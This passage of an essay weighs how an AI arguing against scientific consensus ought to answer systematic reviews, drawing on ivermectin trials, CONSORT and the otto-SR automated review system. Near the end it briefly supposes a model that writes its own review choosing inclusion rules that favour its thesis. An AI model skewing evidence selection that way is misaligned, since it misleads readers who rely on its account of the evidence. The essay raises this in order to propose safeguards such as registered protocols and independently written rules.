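A dissenter could object that systematic reviews mostly repeat what a field already believes. Reviewers can pool only the studies that researchers ran and journals published, so questions that the field ignores don't get reviewed. If all 48 studies in a review used a test that can't detect the injury, the review will report no injury, with a narrow margin of error.

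These complaints would be decisive against a rule that made an AI defer to reviews, but they are much weaker against a rule that lets it respond to them. If the test can't detect the injury, the AI can say so in one sentence that covers all 48 studies, and showing that they share a flaw will strengthen its case. The rule is most demanding for a dissenter who has no general objection and simply prefers six studies to 43 others.

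Systematic reviews don't always support established opinion. A review of beta amyloid in muscle would have had to include the papers that Greenberg found the field ignoring. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of heart attacks by Hahn and Teutsch, who estimated that more than 150,000 Americans a year had died because researchers didn't keep a running total of trial results. Doctors had failed to use aspirin and other effective treatments and kept using ineffective drugs for irregular heartbeat. A dissenter who cited a pooled analysis of the trials would have been right.

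Deferring to reviews is still a sensible policy for an AI answering everyday questions. Someone who only wants to know whether to take a drug will usually do best with the conclusion of a good recent review. The policy fails when reviews disagree, as they did on ivermectin, because the AI has to decide which one to defer to. It would also have prevented an AI that noticed the anomalies in the Elgazzar trial from mentioning them until reviewers had recognized them.

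Answering a review can also lead to a better question than either side started with. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* pooled 12 trials with 3,901 patients and tested whether the results depended on where the trials took place. The effect on deaths varied with how common strongyloidiasis, a parasitic worm infection, was in the region, and where it was rare there was no evidence that ivermectin prevented deaths. Ivermectin kills the worms, which can become deadly in patients who take steroids for Covid-19, so some of the favourable trials may have measured a real benefit that came from killing the worms rather than treating Covid-19. An advocate of ivermectin who simply deferred to the consensus or cited only the favourable trials would not have found this.

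When no systematic review exists, the rule should let the AI say so. CONSORT, the checklist for trial reports, already allows this. As Jia and colleagues quote it, a report should include a citation to a systematic review of similar trials "or a note of the absence of such trials". An AI should also have to show the search behind such a note, because it could claim that there is no review as easily as it could claim that there is no evidence. The rule need not cover dissent that anyone can verify directly, such as the attack on HAWK.

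### Reviews made by AI

An AI that finds no suitable review could produce one. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) tested otto-SR, a system that automates most of the review process. When screening search results, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, while pairs of human reviewers kept 81.7%. It then redid and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. In the typical review, it wrongly excluded no studies and found two eligible ones that the original authors had probably missed. With the updated evidence, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and another lost one.

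The 96.7% covers only studies that a search had already returned, not those that no query would find. Even so, losing a few studies by accident seldom matters much. In the sixty-study example, a review that kept all six harm studies would have to lose at least 41 of the other 54 before the evidence stopped favouring safety. A review is unlikely to lose that many through carelessness, but it could easily exclude them with a convenient inclusion rule.

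A model that reviews the evidence for its own argument can choose rules that favor its thesis, whereas Otto-SR was not used to argue for a thesis. A published review is valuable mainly because the arguer had no part in it. Ignoring the model's own review entirely would be too strict, since *The Lancet* invites trial authors to carry out their own reviews. But the model's review should supplement published reviews, not replace them, and it deserves more weight if the model registered the protocol and someone else wrote the inclusion rules.

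The model could also use the published review to test its disagreement with the consensus. It could first apply the review's rules for selecting studies and show that it gets the same list. It could then change one rule at a time and report the result after each change. If the evidence favours safety until the model adds a minimum study length, and favours harm afterwards, readers know that the whole dispute is about how long the injury takes to appear.

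The model's users would have to disclose how they ran it. When authors use AI to develop a review, *The Lancet* asks them to describe the tool, its version and, where applicable, the prompts, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. The Grok 3 authors compared their prompts to a human scientist's private thoughts, but a prompt that tells a model which studies to look for is closer to the search terms that journals already ask people who write reviews to report.
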